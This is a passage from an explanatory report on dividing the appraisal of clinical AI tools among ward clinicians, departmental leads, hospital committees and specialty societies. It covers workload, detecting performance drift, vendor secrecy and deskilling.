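| Departmental lead | Results in the department's own patients; the number of alerts; how staff respond; recent changes | How the department uses the tool, and what training staff need |
| Hospital committee | Training data and labels; validation and calibration by patient group; evidence of benefit; regulatory status and contract terms | Whether to buy, monitor, change or suspend the tool |

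Under this division, a ward doctor can leave calculating the calibration slope to others, but she has to know that a stated risk of 20% can be wrong. She also needs someone to tell her whether it is wrong in her hospital. A good committee would therefore publish a short summary for staff with the local figures, along with its approval of the tool.

The published documents cover the departmental lead's role least, yet some problems are visible only at that level. A nurse who ignores an alert may not know that most of the ward does the same, but the lead can see the pattern and ask the committee for a different threshold.

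*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (2025) covers how hospitals can evaluate a tool and later monitor it. Its developers wrote it because existing frameworks often lacked practical guidance for health systems. They reviewed the literature and interviewed stakeholders, including patients.

### Whether individual clinicians can do the appraisal

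There are some good arguments for having clinicians appraise tools themselves. Clinicians answer for their patients' care, and under the US medical boards' policy, physicians are responsible for how they use AI. Clinicians also notice things that a committee would miss, such as a label that doesn't match the disease they treat. Many work in small practices that have no committee. For a family doctor choosing a product alone, a guide such as EASIER may be the only structured help available.

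The main argument against using these checklists is the time they take. The five parts of the AMA's guide contain 16 baseline checks, 12 follow-up questions and 17 warning signs, or 45 points in all. If each point took ten minutes, a physician would need seven and a half hours to review one tool. In a hospital with 200 doctors, reviewing the tool would take 1,500 hours if each doctor did it separately, but under 40 in total if a committee of five did it for everyone.

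A single clinician also sees too few cases to notice when a model's performance drops. Detecting a fall in PPV from 27% to 20% takes about 300 alerts, and a doctor who sees two a week would need almost three years to collect them. By then the vendor would probably have changed the model. Training cannot fix this, because the information exists only in the combined records of many clinicians.

Vendors may not answer an individual doctor's questions about a model. The American College of Physicians notes in a position paper that developers can keep a model's specifications and development methods secret, and that regulatory scrutiny and validation may lag behind or be missing. A hospital about to sign a contract is much more likely to get answers.

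Institutions that take on this work may still do it badly. Many hospitals in California's inquiry had taken the vendor's word about bias, and the clinicians whom Mingels and Penders studied reported little organisational support. The FDA can't make up for all of these failings, since some devices reach the market without its review.

Some doctors may also become less able to catch errors as they rely more on AI. According to TechTarget, the JAMA article in favour of care by AI alone predicts that AI will erode physicians' skills. If that prediction is right, hospitals have another reason to test tools thoroughly before use, because doctors would be less likely to notice what the tests had missed.

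The case for having institutions do the general appraisal is stronger, mainly because they can count outcomes across many patients. But a committee that approved a sepsis score last year can't know that tonight's patient takes a beta blocker that keeps his pulse slow. Only the clinician can check for that, which takes seconds if the committee has already told staff which inputs the score uses.

Small practices have too few patients and staff to test products locally. Specialty societies or groups of practices could instead appraise common products once and share the results, listing the types of patient on whom the products have not been tested. Each practice would then only have to check whether it treats patients of those types.
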